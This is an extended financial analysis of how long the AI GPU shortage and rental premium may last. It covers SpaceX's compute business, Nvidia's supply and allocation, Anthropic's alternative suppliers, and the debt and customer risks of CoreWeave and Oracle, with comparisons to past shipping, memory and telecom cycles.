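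High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor so that the processor can read data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large volumes. Making HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. In December 2025, Micron expected the first output from its new Idaho factory in mid-2027, and Samsung planned to open its next large factory in 2028.

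Access to power varies by location. Dominion Energy, which supplies the data centers of northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that the average wait for a large transformer is 128 weeks. Some builders avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. According to 凤凰网, Musk says SpaceX can open a data center in eight or nine months, while competitors usually need two and a half years.

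These limits help explain how servers could go unsold in November during a shortage. A buyer can't use a server without a powered building to put it in, and a developer that needs computing now can't use a data center that opens in 2028. If power becomes the tightest limit, more of the premium will go to owners of working sites. SpaceX would benefit, at least while it can still get chips for its sites.

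### How fast demand must grow to keep up

Nvidia's forecasts suggest that supply will grow quickly. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, including $107.6 billion from data centers, and expects about $130 billion in the current quarter. It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

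Nvidia's supply commitments, which are its promises to buy parts, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). These commitments make a later surplus of chips more likely, because Nvidia will have a strong reason to sell the chips made from those parts even if demand weakens.

A simple formula shows how long a shortage can last when supply is growing this fast. Let *s* be the number of GPUs customers would rent at the break-even price, divided by the number available. If supply grows at a yearly rate *g* and demand at a yearly rate *d*, the shortage ends after

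T = ln(s) / ln((1 + g)/(1 + d)) years

Suppose that customers would rent 1.5 times the current supply at the break-even price, and that supply grows 75% a year.

| Yearly growth in demand | Shortage ends after | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 years | autumn 2028 |
| 50% | 2.6 years | summer 2029 |
| 60% | 4.5 years | mid-2031 |
| 75% or more | never, at these rates | – |

The shortage would last two and a half times as long with demand growth of 60% as with 40%, though both rates would look like a boom. Nobody can forecast demand for computing accurately enough to know which rate to expect, so any single end date would be more precise than the forecasts justify.

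The 75% is also only a rough guide to supply, because Nvidia's forecast is for revenue, which also rises when prices do. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. But each new generation does more work per chip, so computing power can grow faster than the number of GPUs.

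### How Nvidia decides who gets chips

On its November earnings call, Nvidia said that it charges customers the same prices for its chips and gives priority to those whose sites and funding are ready, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

Nvidia's policy of rationing chips helps create SpaceX's premium, because a company that gets an allocation can buy at the ordinary price and rent the chips out at the scarcity price. If Nvidia auctioned its chips, buyers would bid up the price until little profit was left in renting them out. Nvidia could also take back part of that profit by raising its prices. In the five-year break-even calculation, each additional $10,000 per GPU reduces the owner's profit on a newly bought chip by 30 cents an hour. Nvidia's suppliers could in turn take part of Nvidia's profit by charging it more. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026)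 describes TSMC as increasingly open about using its bargaining power.

The rule about readiness favors SpaceX because SpaceX builds quickly. Musk's personal access to Huang has probably helped too. In 2024, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told analysts that he and Musk had begged Huang for GPUs over dinner. But Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company while the board looks for a successor. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) concludes that Nvidia can operate without its founder but has not shown who will set its direction. Nvidia's product plans run to 2028 and its supply agreements to the end of the decade, so a change in leadership is unlikely to reduce the number of chips, but it could more easily change who receives them.

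The U.S. government can also change how long the shortage lasts. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-center computing chips to China in its forecast for the current quarter, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. If the United States allowed large sales to China, fewer chips would be left for other buyers and the shortage would last longer.

SpaceX would need about half of Nvidia's data-center sales to expand as fast as Musk expects in 2027. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of computing at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 more in 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租算力* (2026). If Nvidia's first quarter brought in about $80 billion, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $420 billion, and 75% growth would take it to about $740 billion the next year. At Huang's estimate of $50 billion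 per gigawatt, with two-thirds of that going to Nvidia, its data-center sales would then equip about 20 gigawatts.

Nvidia is unlikely to supply SpaceX with 10 gigawatts of chips while it also supplies Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and the neoclouds. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX's own prospectus warned that it needed far more AI chips than it could get. If SpaceX did get the 10 gigawatts, it would add a great deal of capacity to the market where it hopes to keep charging a premium.

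### Customers' own capacity

The companies that pay the premium have the strongest reason to escape it. Anthropic has been signing agreements with other suppliers since before it rented anything from SpaceX:

| Supplier | Capacity for Anthropic | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | up to 1 million of its own AI chips, over 1 gigawatt | during 2026 |
| Microsoft | up to 1 gigawatt, with a $30 billion commitment | no public date |
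| AMD | up to 2 gigawatts | first gigawatt in the first half of 2027 |
| TeraWulf | about 0.4 gigawatts | late 2027 to 2028 |

Amazon is Anthropic's longest-standing large supplier and runs a very large cluster of its own Trainium chips for the company. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on computing, some of which will go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). AMD, whose GPUs compete with Nvidia's, is to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. TeraWulf's agreement is a twenty-year lease, which is normal for a building and its power supply but far longer than the life of a chip.

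These amounts are large compared with what Anthropic rents from SpaceX. At the HSBC estimate of $22 million to $50 million of revenue per megawatt, the full fee of $3.1 billion a month would pay for 0.7 to 1.7 gigawatts. AMD's first gigawatt alone could replace a large part of that, and it is due around when Anthropic can first leave SpaceX.

Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX's capacity first. Anthropic can cancel that rental and save the whole fee, while using capacity it already owns or has promised to pay for costs little extra.

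In November, reports said Anthropic might stop renting from SpaceX after mid-2027. Musk replied on X that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back, but that he thought the opposite might happen, 凤凰网科技 reported. In May, Musk had said SpaceX "might need it back" if computing became very scarce.

Musk's reply is credible as long as other customers will pay about $11 an hour to rent a Blackwell GPU, but it is less credible if Anthropic leaves because computing capacity has become plentiful. Neither company has announced a decision.

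Whether the new capacity replaces SpaceX's or adds to it depends on Anthropic's growth. Suppose Anthropic uses 5 gigawatts today and receives 2.4 more from AMD and TeraWulf by early 2028. If it then needs 8 gigawatts, it is still 0.6 short and has to keep all the capacity it rents from SpaceX. If its needs are less than a fifth lower, at 6.5 gigawatts, it can give up 0.9 gigawatts, which may be most of what it rents from SpaceX.

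AI developers are also buying directly from Nvidia. Kress said that the leading developers would account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue this year and that some had begun building their own data centers, according to 东方财富网. These projects face the same waits for power and transformers as other data centers, so most of this capacity won't reduce rental demand until 2028.

### Other chips and other sellers

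Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips designed for AI work. Google uses them for its own models and rents them to customers, including Anthropic. A developer that can run its models on TPUs or Amazon's Trainium has less reason to pay Nvidia's or SpaceX's prices, though it must first adapt its software.

More TPUs don't automatically increase the industry's total computing capacity, because TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and both need high-bandwidth memory. When Google gets more of TSMC's output, Nvidia or another customer may get less. Alternatives to Nvidia's chips can still reduce the scarcity premium by doing more work with the same factory capacity and electricity, and they weaken the position of providers that can offer only Nvidia chips. They will do much more to end the shortage once new factories open.

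New rental companies can enter the market faster than new chipmakers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a possible deal between Meta and Anthropic that would be worth up to about $420 million a month. That is 13% of what Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX, so Meta alone would not replace SpaceX.

Neoclouds are expanding as well. Nvidia's sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses rose 195% in a year to $47.5 billion. Companies receiving its new Vera Rubin systems include CoreWeave, Nebius, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which rent out computing. As these systems come online, SpaceX could lose much of the premium it earns on its Blackwell chips, even while the newest chips stay scarce.

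### What could keep demand ahead of supply

AI use is growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October, according to Kress, about twice what Antoine Chkaiban expected in May. The cloud industry's backlog rose from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. Backlogs can overstate demand, since one developer may sign with several suppliers for work it hopes to have. But customers who break these contracts usually have to pay.

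Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, increase how much computing each user needs. A chatbot answers a question in seconds, while an agent working for hours may call the model hundreds of times to read files, write code, check the result and try again. One person can also run several agents at once. Kress said agents accounted for about 80% of all tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. She expected demand from agents to continue through 2028.

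Nvidia wants investors to believe this. Its evidence from rental prices is stronger, because customers pay those prices. Kress reported that some customers had renewed multi-year Hopper contracts at up to twice the original price. But those renewals came before most of the weakness brokers reported at the end of November.

Construction delays would also prolong the shortage. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during her campaign for a pause in approving new data centers, 凤凰网 reported. Fewer new sites would raise the rent on existing ones, and Chamath Palihapitiya uses this argument to support a higher price from Anthropic. But SpaceX is also building in Texas, so a valuation should include both the higher price a pause could bring it in Memphis and the capacity it could lose.

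### Why cheaper AI can raise or lower demand for GPUs

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question, a 750-fold reduction.

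By making AI cheaper, such a fall also makes more tasks worth doing. Without those new tasks, it would soon leave most GPUs idle. William Stanley Jevons observed a similar effect in 1865. Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many more uses for them.

Suppose that each task needs only 1/*k* of the GPU time it needed before and that its price falls by the same factor. If the number of tasks grows by a factor of *k* to the power *e*, total demand for GPU time changes by a factor of

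k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

The exponent *e*, the price elasticity, measures how strongly use responds to price. With *k* = 13, demand for GPU time rises 67% in a year if *e* = 1.2 and falls 40% if *e* = 0.8. When costs fall this quickly, a small change in how customers respond can turn a shortage into a surplus.

Recent evidence favors an exponent above 1. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia said that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, so use had to grow about 2.5-fold for total spending on tokens to stay the same. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, weekly token use grew 3.5-fold in three months. OpenRouter is a small part of the market and its growth partly reflects developers switching to it, so the whole industry probably grew more slowly. Customers also move to harder tasks as the easy ones become cheap, so the average task may use at least as much GPU time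 as before.

The rent SpaceX can charge depends on how much money a customer can make from an hour of GPU time, which is the number of tasks it can complete in that hour multiplied by the profit on each. Better software lets the customer complete more tasks, but competition between developers lowers the profit on each one. The rent can fall even while the GPUs are fully used if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cut their prices faster than their software improves.

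### Training pauses and legal limits

Developers have paused some training for safety reasons. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Such short pauses should have little effect on GPU rents, because a developer can use the chips to serve users in the meantime and usually has to pay for them anyway.

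A legal limit on AI development could do much more damage. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it. If a similar law took effect, developers would still need GPUs to run existing models but would have little reason to pay extra for huge clusters delivered at once, which is the part of the premium that most sets SpaceX apart from other owners. The possibility of slower development was one of the worries behind a sharp fall in Asian chip shares in October, 박 reported.

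### What happened in earlier shortages

The most similar case is the GPU shortage of 2023, when the premium on one-year H100 contracts almost disappeared within about a year. It fell so quickly partly because packaging was a major bottleneck, and TSMC could expand packaging in about a year. Processor factories and grid connections take longer, so the present shortage may well outlast the previous one. The premium also returned in 2026, so a fall in rents may not be permanent.

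Shipping has a much longer record. An owner can charter out a ship for a daily fee, much as SpaceX rents out a GPU. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), the economists Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied ships that carry dry cargo such as coal and grain, using about 35 years of monthly data starting in 1976. For each month, they compared the income from a ship with used-ship prices and orders for new ships. They then calculated the return to an investor who bought a ship, rented it out and later resold it.

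High income led shipowners to pay more for used ships and order more new ones, but it also predicted poor returns. A new ship took roughly 18 to 36 months to arrive. By then, rivals' ships were arriving too, and both income and used-ship prices fell. Greenwood and Hanson found that predicted returns in the strongest booms were below those on safe assets. Returns that low are hard to explain as a reward for risk, even if investors consider ships less risky in a boom.

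In one model of the shipping market, shipowners make two mistakes, and the size of each was estimated from the data. Owners expect unusually high demand to last longer than it does, and they give too little weight to how many ships their competitors will order. Modest errors of both kinds are enough to produce very large swings in prices and investment.

SpaceX's forecast for AI computing revenue depends on rents staying high after it and its competitors have all expanded. According to IT之家, the company expects $300 billion to $500 billion once it has 10 gigawatts running. To reach that, it would have to earn Musk's figure of $30 to $50 per watt on all 10 gigawatts.

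The comparison with ships has limits. A surplus of ships can depress rents for a very long time because a ship can work for 25 years, while old GPUs lose their value within several years. Demand for AI is also growing far faster than demand for dry cargo ever did. And TSMC and Nvidia limit how many GPUs owners can order, so their caution may prevent some of the overbuilding that shipyards allowed.

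Profits can disappear quickly in an industry with only a few large suppliers, as they did in memory chips. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, and its net profit of $8.7 billion became a loss of $5.8 billion. Memory makers had expanded during the pandemic, and then customers who had stockpiled chips stopped buying. Micron cut its capital expenditure from $12.1 billion to $7.7 billion, and its revenue reached a record $37.4 billion in 2025. Memory is scarce now partly because of the industry's cuts in 2023.

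Nobody can stockpile GPU-hours, so demand for GPU rental should not collapse in quite the same way as demand for memory chips did. But developers can reserve more capacity than they need and sublet the excess later, as some start-ups were doing by December. Memory makers could help end their surplus by producing less, but owners of installed GPUs will keep renting them out as long as the rent covers the running cost.

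The telecom boom of the late 1990s shows that fast growth in use does not guarantee high prices. Executives at WorldCom, a US network company, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing nearly 13-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was doubling about once a year. Companies laid far too much optical fiber, while new equipment let each strand carry many more signals. In 2001, Merrill Lynch estimated that US carriers were using less than 3% of their fiber capacity.

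Traffic kept growing rapidly through the crash, but Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, still went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. Investors later bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million.

SpaceX has an advantage that fiber owners lacked, because customers are already using nearly all GPUs, while most of the fiber had never carried any traffic. But a GPU that sits idle for three years loses much of its value, whereas unused fiber kept most of its usefulness for decades, so later owners could profit from buying it cheaply.

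### Three scenarios for the premium

The scenarios below start from SpaceX's reported rent of about $11 an hour for a Blackwell at the end of November, which is $8.21 above the five-year break-even price. The later figures are assumptions based on the supply dates and past cycles above. The last column gives the total premium one GPU would earn over three years if the premium fell steadily between the dates shown.

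| Premium per GPU-hour | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 | Total per GPU, 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early end | $1 | $0 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Gradual decline | $4 | $1 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Long shortage | $8 | $6 | $4 | $176,000 |

In the early scenario, the scarcity ends by December 2027. Rents keep falling from their November level as Vera Rubin systems open and developers sublet capacity they no longer need. AMD delivers Anthropic's first gigawatt on time, and Anthropic gives SpaceX notice in the first half of the year. The first signs would be lower rents in January and February, rising stocks of unsold Nvidia servers, and new customers refusing to pay large advances. SpaceX would earn 90% of the three-year premium in 2027, so even a short delay in opening a site would be expensive.

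In a third scenario, scarcity eases gradually until 2029 as demand keeps growing but supply grows faster. Anthropic stays with SpaceX at a lower fee or gives up only part of the capacity. TSMC's Arizona factory and Micron's Idaho factory open on schedule in 2027, and their output reaches data centers during 2028. Investors would see GPUs stay fully rented while rents fell, with two-year contracts priced well below one-year contracts. Rubin GPUs would earn a clear premium after Blackwell GPUs had lost most of theirs.

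In a long shortage, GPUs stay scarce past 2029 because use of agents grows faster than the supply of chips, or because a lack of power or permits keeps owners from installing the chips they can buy. Important signs in 2027 would be a pause in Texas approvals, delays at TSMC's new factories, and another non-cancelable period in Anthropic's agreements. By 2028, customers would still be renewing contracts for old Blackwells at or above the original price. Higher prices for long-term contracts would be especially good evidence that customers expect the shortage to continue.

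The gradual decline is the most likely of the three. TSMC's warning about 2027 makes a very early end less probable, since its customers would have to cut their plans soon after confirming them. But for the premium to stay near today's level until 2029, demand would have to keep up with one of the fastest industrial expansions ever. The discounts on five-year contracts suggest that few large customers expect that.

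## Whether the customers can pay and the owner can carry its debt

An owner that expects rents to fall can protect itself by signing long contracts while rents are still high. CoreWeave has signed such contracts, so a fall in rents in 2028 would not change what most of its customers owe. But the customers must still be able to pay, and CoreWeave has borrowed almost $47 billion, much of it from lenders who are relying on those customers' payments.

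### What a default would cost

Suppose a customer agrees to pay $3.80 per GPU-hour for five years, about the price in Nvidia's contract with IREN. After two years, rents have fallen to $2 and the customer goes bankrupt with $99,900 per GPU left to pay on its contract. If the owner takes six months to find a new tenant and then charges $2 until the original end date, it collects $43,800 per GPU, which is $56,100 less than the original customer would have paid.

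The loss is this large because rents have fallen, which is when customers are most likely to default. An AI developer usually runs out of money when its users spend less or its investors stop funding it, and either would also reduce demand for GPUs. Even a customer that can still pay may ask for a lower price, knowing that the owner would get even less from anyone else. A long contract therefore protects the owner from falling rents only while the customer stays solvent and honors the contract.

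The expected loss is

chance of default × (remaining contract value − rent from a new tenant − unused prepayments − guarantees)

If the customer had paid 20% of the contract in advance, credited evenly over the five years, about $20,000 of the prepayment per GPU would be unused at the time of the default. If the owner could keep that money, its loss would fall to $36,100. At a 20% chance of default, the expected loss would be $7,200, or 7% of the remaining contract value.

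To estimate these amounts for a real company, an investor needs to check:

- How much of the revenue and backlog comes from the largest customers. One default can ruin an owner with two customers, but an owner with fifty can usually absorb it.
- Whether each customer's cash flow covers everything it has promised to all its suppliers. Anthropic's full fee to SpaceX is $37 billion a year, or 46% of the $81 billion annual rate that its revenue reached in October. Its longer-term commitments for 2027 add $29.2 billion, if they don't already include SpaceX. The two together would take 82% of revenue at the October rate, so Anthropic needs further growth or new investment to pay for both.
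- How much customers have paid in advance, and whether the owner must return any of it if it delivers late.
- Who guarantees the payments, for how much and for how long. A contract with a large company's subsidiary may not oblige the large company to pay.
- What the owner could recover by renting out or selling the GPUs, and whether its lenders have first claim on them.

### CoreWeave's customers

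CoreWeave (2026) reported that one customer provided 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and another provided 20%. A year earlier, the largest customer's share was 72%. That customer was probably Microsoft, which provided 62% of revenue in 2024. The largest customer's share of the backlog also fell, from 85% at the start of 2025 to no more than 35% by late that year, according to the stock-analysis site Alpha Spread.

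More customers do not necessarily make CoreWeave's income safer. Microsoft has one of the highest credit ratings of any company, while OpenAI, which has agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion, has been losing money. In a filing quoted in *Primary documents*, CoreWeave warned that private customers, such as OpenAI, and early-stage customers may carry a higher risk of insolvency. Meta, which has signed contracts worth more than $35 billion, is a much safer customer than OpenAI.

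CoreWeave expected to earn 36% of its $98.8 billion of remaining performance obligations in the two years to March 2028, 39% in the next two years, and the remaining 25% in the three years after that. About $25 billion depends on customers still being able to pay after March 2030. The $98.8 billion already excludes CoreWeave's estimate of the revenue it will lose to late delivery and service credits.

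### How CoreWeave borrows against contracts and chips

Many of CoreWeave's loans are tied to particular customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of the loan agreements. They work roughly as follows:

1. CoreWeave creates a subsidiary to hold the customer contracts and the GPUs that serve them.
2. Lenders promise the subsidiary a fixed amount, which it draws as the equipment arrives. The parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., pays for the rest of the equipment.
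3. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's own account. The loan has first claim on this cash, and the parent receives what is left.

The loan terms depend heavily on the customer's credit. Under one agreement, lenders finance 90% of the equipment if the customer has an investment-grade rating, which means rating agencies consider default unlikely. For other customers, they finance only 60% and charge up to 13 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate for overnight loans in dollars. The cheapest of the seven loans has an interest rate 2.25 points above SOFR.

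The loans also limit how much CoreWeave can help a struggling customer. Under one agreement, if CoreWeave cuts the price of certain contracts or shortens them, the repayment schedule stays the same unless the lenders consent, so the missing money has to come from elsewhere. The parent company guarantees most of the loans, so a problem with one customer can affect the rest of the company.

The loans held by subsidiaries make up less than half of CoreWeave's debt:

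| CoreWeave's debt, September 30, 2026 | Amount | First source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Three older contract-backed loans | $6.4 billion | those customers' payments |
| Four newer contract-backed loans | $11.2 billion | those customers' payments |
| Bonds, convertible notes, supplier credit and other debt | about $29 billion | mostly the parent's own cash |

The parent can use only the money left in the subsidiaries after they have paid their lenders. That makes the parent's own debt riskier, so investors charge much more for it. This debt has also been CoreWeave's main source of money. In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave's debt grew by $25.9 billion, of which $14.5 billion came from the parent's bonds and its convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares.

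### Growth and interest in the third quarter

CoreWeave's revenue rose to $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it made an operating profit of $207 million. Net interest of $846 million was about four times that profit, and the company lost $709 million. Its backlog reached $132.5 billion, up from $104 billion in June, according to Dina.

The backlog is 2.8 times the debt of $46.9 billion, which makes the debt look safer than it is. If running costs take the same share of revenue as in 2025, the backlog will leave about $58 billion after those costs, or $74 billion before the cost of shares granted to employees. CoreWeave must use that money to repay its debt with interest and must also buy much of the equipment it needs to fulfill the backlog, since it has 4.6 gigawatts of power under contract but only 1.7 gigawatts running. It plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion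 in 2026 alone. GPUs that keep earning after their first contracts end would help to pay for the debt and equipment.

CoreWeave's profit is growing faster than its interest. In the third quarter, operating profit before share grants and some other costs covered 45% of the interest. The company's guidance, as Global Data Center Hub reports it, implies $747 million to $847 million of this profit in the fourth quarter, against interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion. That would raise coverage to between 65% and 81%. CoreWeave could cover its interest in 2027 if its new sites open on time and it can borrow at reasonable rates, but its lenders became much less willing to lend in October.

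### The October sell-off

On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. The yield is the annual return to an investor who buys a bond at its current price and receives every payment due, so it rises when the price falls. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found no single cause. US inflation figures published that morning were higher than expected, which briefly pushed the yield on ten-year government bonds above 5.3%. Several AI companies had also delayed their stock-market listings. Michael Intrator told staff in a memo that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of technology company and act irrationally.

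CoreWeave's shares lost more than a quarter of their value in the five trading days through October 16, and the yield on one of its bonds, due in 2031, briefly passed 16%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026) gives the average yield for bonds with low credit ratings as 8.41%. Inflation and interest rates affect all these bonds, so most of the gap reflects investors' worries about CoreWeave or businesses like it.

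The fear remained in early November. Owen (2026) reported in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* that a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 yielded more than 16%, although it paid fixed interest of only 9.625% a year. At that yield, an investor would pay about $77 for each $100 that CoreWeave had promised to repay. Insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about eight times as much as insurance against a default by Nvidia.

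A 15% yield implies a considerable risk of default. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default and want a 5.3% return after expected losses, the extra 9.7 points imply a 16% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because investors also demand a reward for taking the risk.

CoreWeave's shares move so sharply partly because they make up a small part of the business's total value. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) put the value of the shares at $22.4 billion on November 10. Adding the company's $46.9 billion of debt brings the value of the whole business to about $69 billion. If that total fell by 10% and the debt kept its full value, shareholders would lose 31%.

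### The turn to prepayments

In November, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave instead planned a loan backed by customer contracts, and early talks pointed to a rate of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on its bonds. Intrator said that most of the capital for 2027 would come from customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

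CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. In effect, a prepayment is a loan that CoreWeave repays in computing. It protects CoreWeave if the customer fails, but it exposes the customer to the risk that CoreWeave fails or delivers late. It also leaves CoreWeave with less cash coming in later, when it still has to run the machines.

The $9 billion will not be enough for 2027. If capital expenditure stays at $37 billion to $39 billion and contract-backed loans cover 70% of it, the limit in CoreWeave's newest facility, CoreWeave would need $11.1 billion to $11.7 billion for the rest. It also has to repay $11.0 billion of debt in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of that debt, or $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, lies outside the contract-backed loans, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion to $18 billion before interest.

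Agrawal expected less than $5 billion of new debt at the parent. Even with that and the $9 billion, CoreWeave must find at least $2 billion more. Its existing business could not easily have supplied that in the third quarter, because operations brought in $1.98 billion, less than the $2.13 billion that customers paid in advance. CoreWeave will probably need more prepayments, more supplier credit or new shares. If it sells shares, existing shareholders would give up part of the company at a price far below September's.

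### What higher interest or a late start costs shareholders

CoreWeave's debt costs 7.9% a year on average. One extra percentage point on all of it would cost $469 million a year, but only new and refinanced debt is likely to become more expensive immediately. If CoreWeave refinanced the $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion mentioned above at 15%, its interest would rise by $340 million to $480 million a year. Its third-quarter operating profit was equivalent to $828 million a year, so the extra interest would use up about half of it.

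A simplified contract shows how little room the owner has for higher interest rates or delays. Suppose the GPUs and other equipment cost $1 billion. For five years, the customer's payments exceed running costs by $280 million a year, and the equipment is worth nothing afterwards. Lenders provide $800 million, which the owner repays in equal yearly installments, and shareholders provide the other $200 million.

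At 7% interest, the loan costs $195 million a year. The customer's payments are about 1.4 times that amount. Two of CoreWeave's loan agreements use the same ratio as a safety margin. Shareholders receive $85 million a year, or $424 million in total, which is $224 million more than they invested.

Suppose the data center opens a year late, after CoreWeave has bought the equipment. Shareholders pay a year's interest with no income, then start repaying the loan. The customer may extend the contract by a year and make all five annual payments, or keep the original end date and make only four.

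| Interest rate | On time | A year late, contract extended | A year late, original end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | +$224 million | +$168 million | −$81 million |
| 10% | +$145 million | +$65 million | −$170 million |
| 15% | +$7 million | −$113 million | −$321 million |

The equipment earns a return of about 12.4% a year if it starts on time. Borrowing at less than that increases the shareholders' return, while borrowing at more reduces it. At an interest rate of 15%, almost all of the gain goes to the lenders, even though the customer pays in full.

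CoreWeave's experience is closer to the milder delay. In November 2025, a developer fell behind on one of its data centers, and CoreWeave cut the midpoint of its revenue forecast for the year from $5.25 billion to $5.10 billion. The customer agreed to a later end date, which preserved the contract's full value, according to *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue* (Gerut, 2025). The customer had good reason to be patient while GPUs were scarce. If rents had fallen below the contract price, the customer would have gained by insisting on the original dates.

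### Oracle's dependence on OpenAI

In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, the database and cloud company, over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue of $57.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2025. OpenAI's own revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion.

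Oracle's remaining performance obligations had reached $553 billion by the end of February 2026. If that total included the whole OpenAI contract, the contract made up 54% of it. Moody's had warned in 2025 about Oracle's reliance on a few AI customers.

OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, enough to pay Oracle's average fee for about two years. But it had also promised $250 billion to Microsoft, $38 billion to Amazon and up to $22.4 billion to CoreWeave. With the Oracle contract, these commitments total more than $600 billion over several years. OpenAI can meet them only if its revenue grows many times over or investors keep contributing very large sums.

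Oracle has to spend most of the money before OpenAI pays. In the quarter that ended in November 2025, its operations generated about $2 billion in cash, and it spent about $12 billion on capital expenditure. It planned to spend about $50 billion in the fiscal year to May 2026, and announced in February that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion in 2026, about half of it from shares and similar securities. It had also committed to $248 billion of leases, mostly for data centers and lasting 15 to 19 years. If OpenAI did not renew after five years, Oracle would need other customers for a decade or more.

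Oracle is still stronger than CoreWeave in one respect, because its software business would survive the loss of OpenAI. It has also begun to pass some of the risk to customers. In March 2026, it said customers for most of its newest large AI contracts either pay for the GPUs in advance or supply their own. Even so, investors worried about CoreWeave's debt also sold Oracle's shares in October, according to a SiliconANGLE report that Wheatley cites.

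### Circular financing

In *circular financing*, a chip maker invests in the companies that buy its chips, lends to them or guarantees their income. Some of the money then returns to the chip maker as sales. For example, Nvidia has invested in OpenAI. OpenAI rents computing from Oracle, which buys Nvidia's GPUs.

Nvidia supports CoreWeave in several ways. It owned close to 13% of the company in August (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*) and bought $2 billion of new shares in 2026. Through April 2032, Nvidia must also buy computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, under an agreement with an initial value of $6.3 billion that CoreWeave (2025) included in its third-quarter results. In August, Nvidia also announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

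Critics argue that such deals can hide weak demand. If CoreWeave uses Nvidia's $2 billion for the 30% of equipment costs that lenders won't finance, it can buy equipment worth $6.7 billion. If two-thirds of that goes to Nvidia, Nvidia makes $4.4 billion in sales from a $2 billion investment. Those sales look the same in Nvidia's accounts as sales to a customer that needed no help. Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, had promised customers $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000. When many of those customers failed, Lucent lost future sales and much of the money it had lent.

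Defenders reply that manufacturers have long helped customers pay for expensive equipment. Carmakers run their own lending businesses, and Boeing finances some of the aircraft it sells. A manufacturer knows what its product is worth and can often find another user if a customer fails, so it can sensibly take risks that a bank would refuse. Nvidia can also help capable young companies build data centers they could not finance alone.

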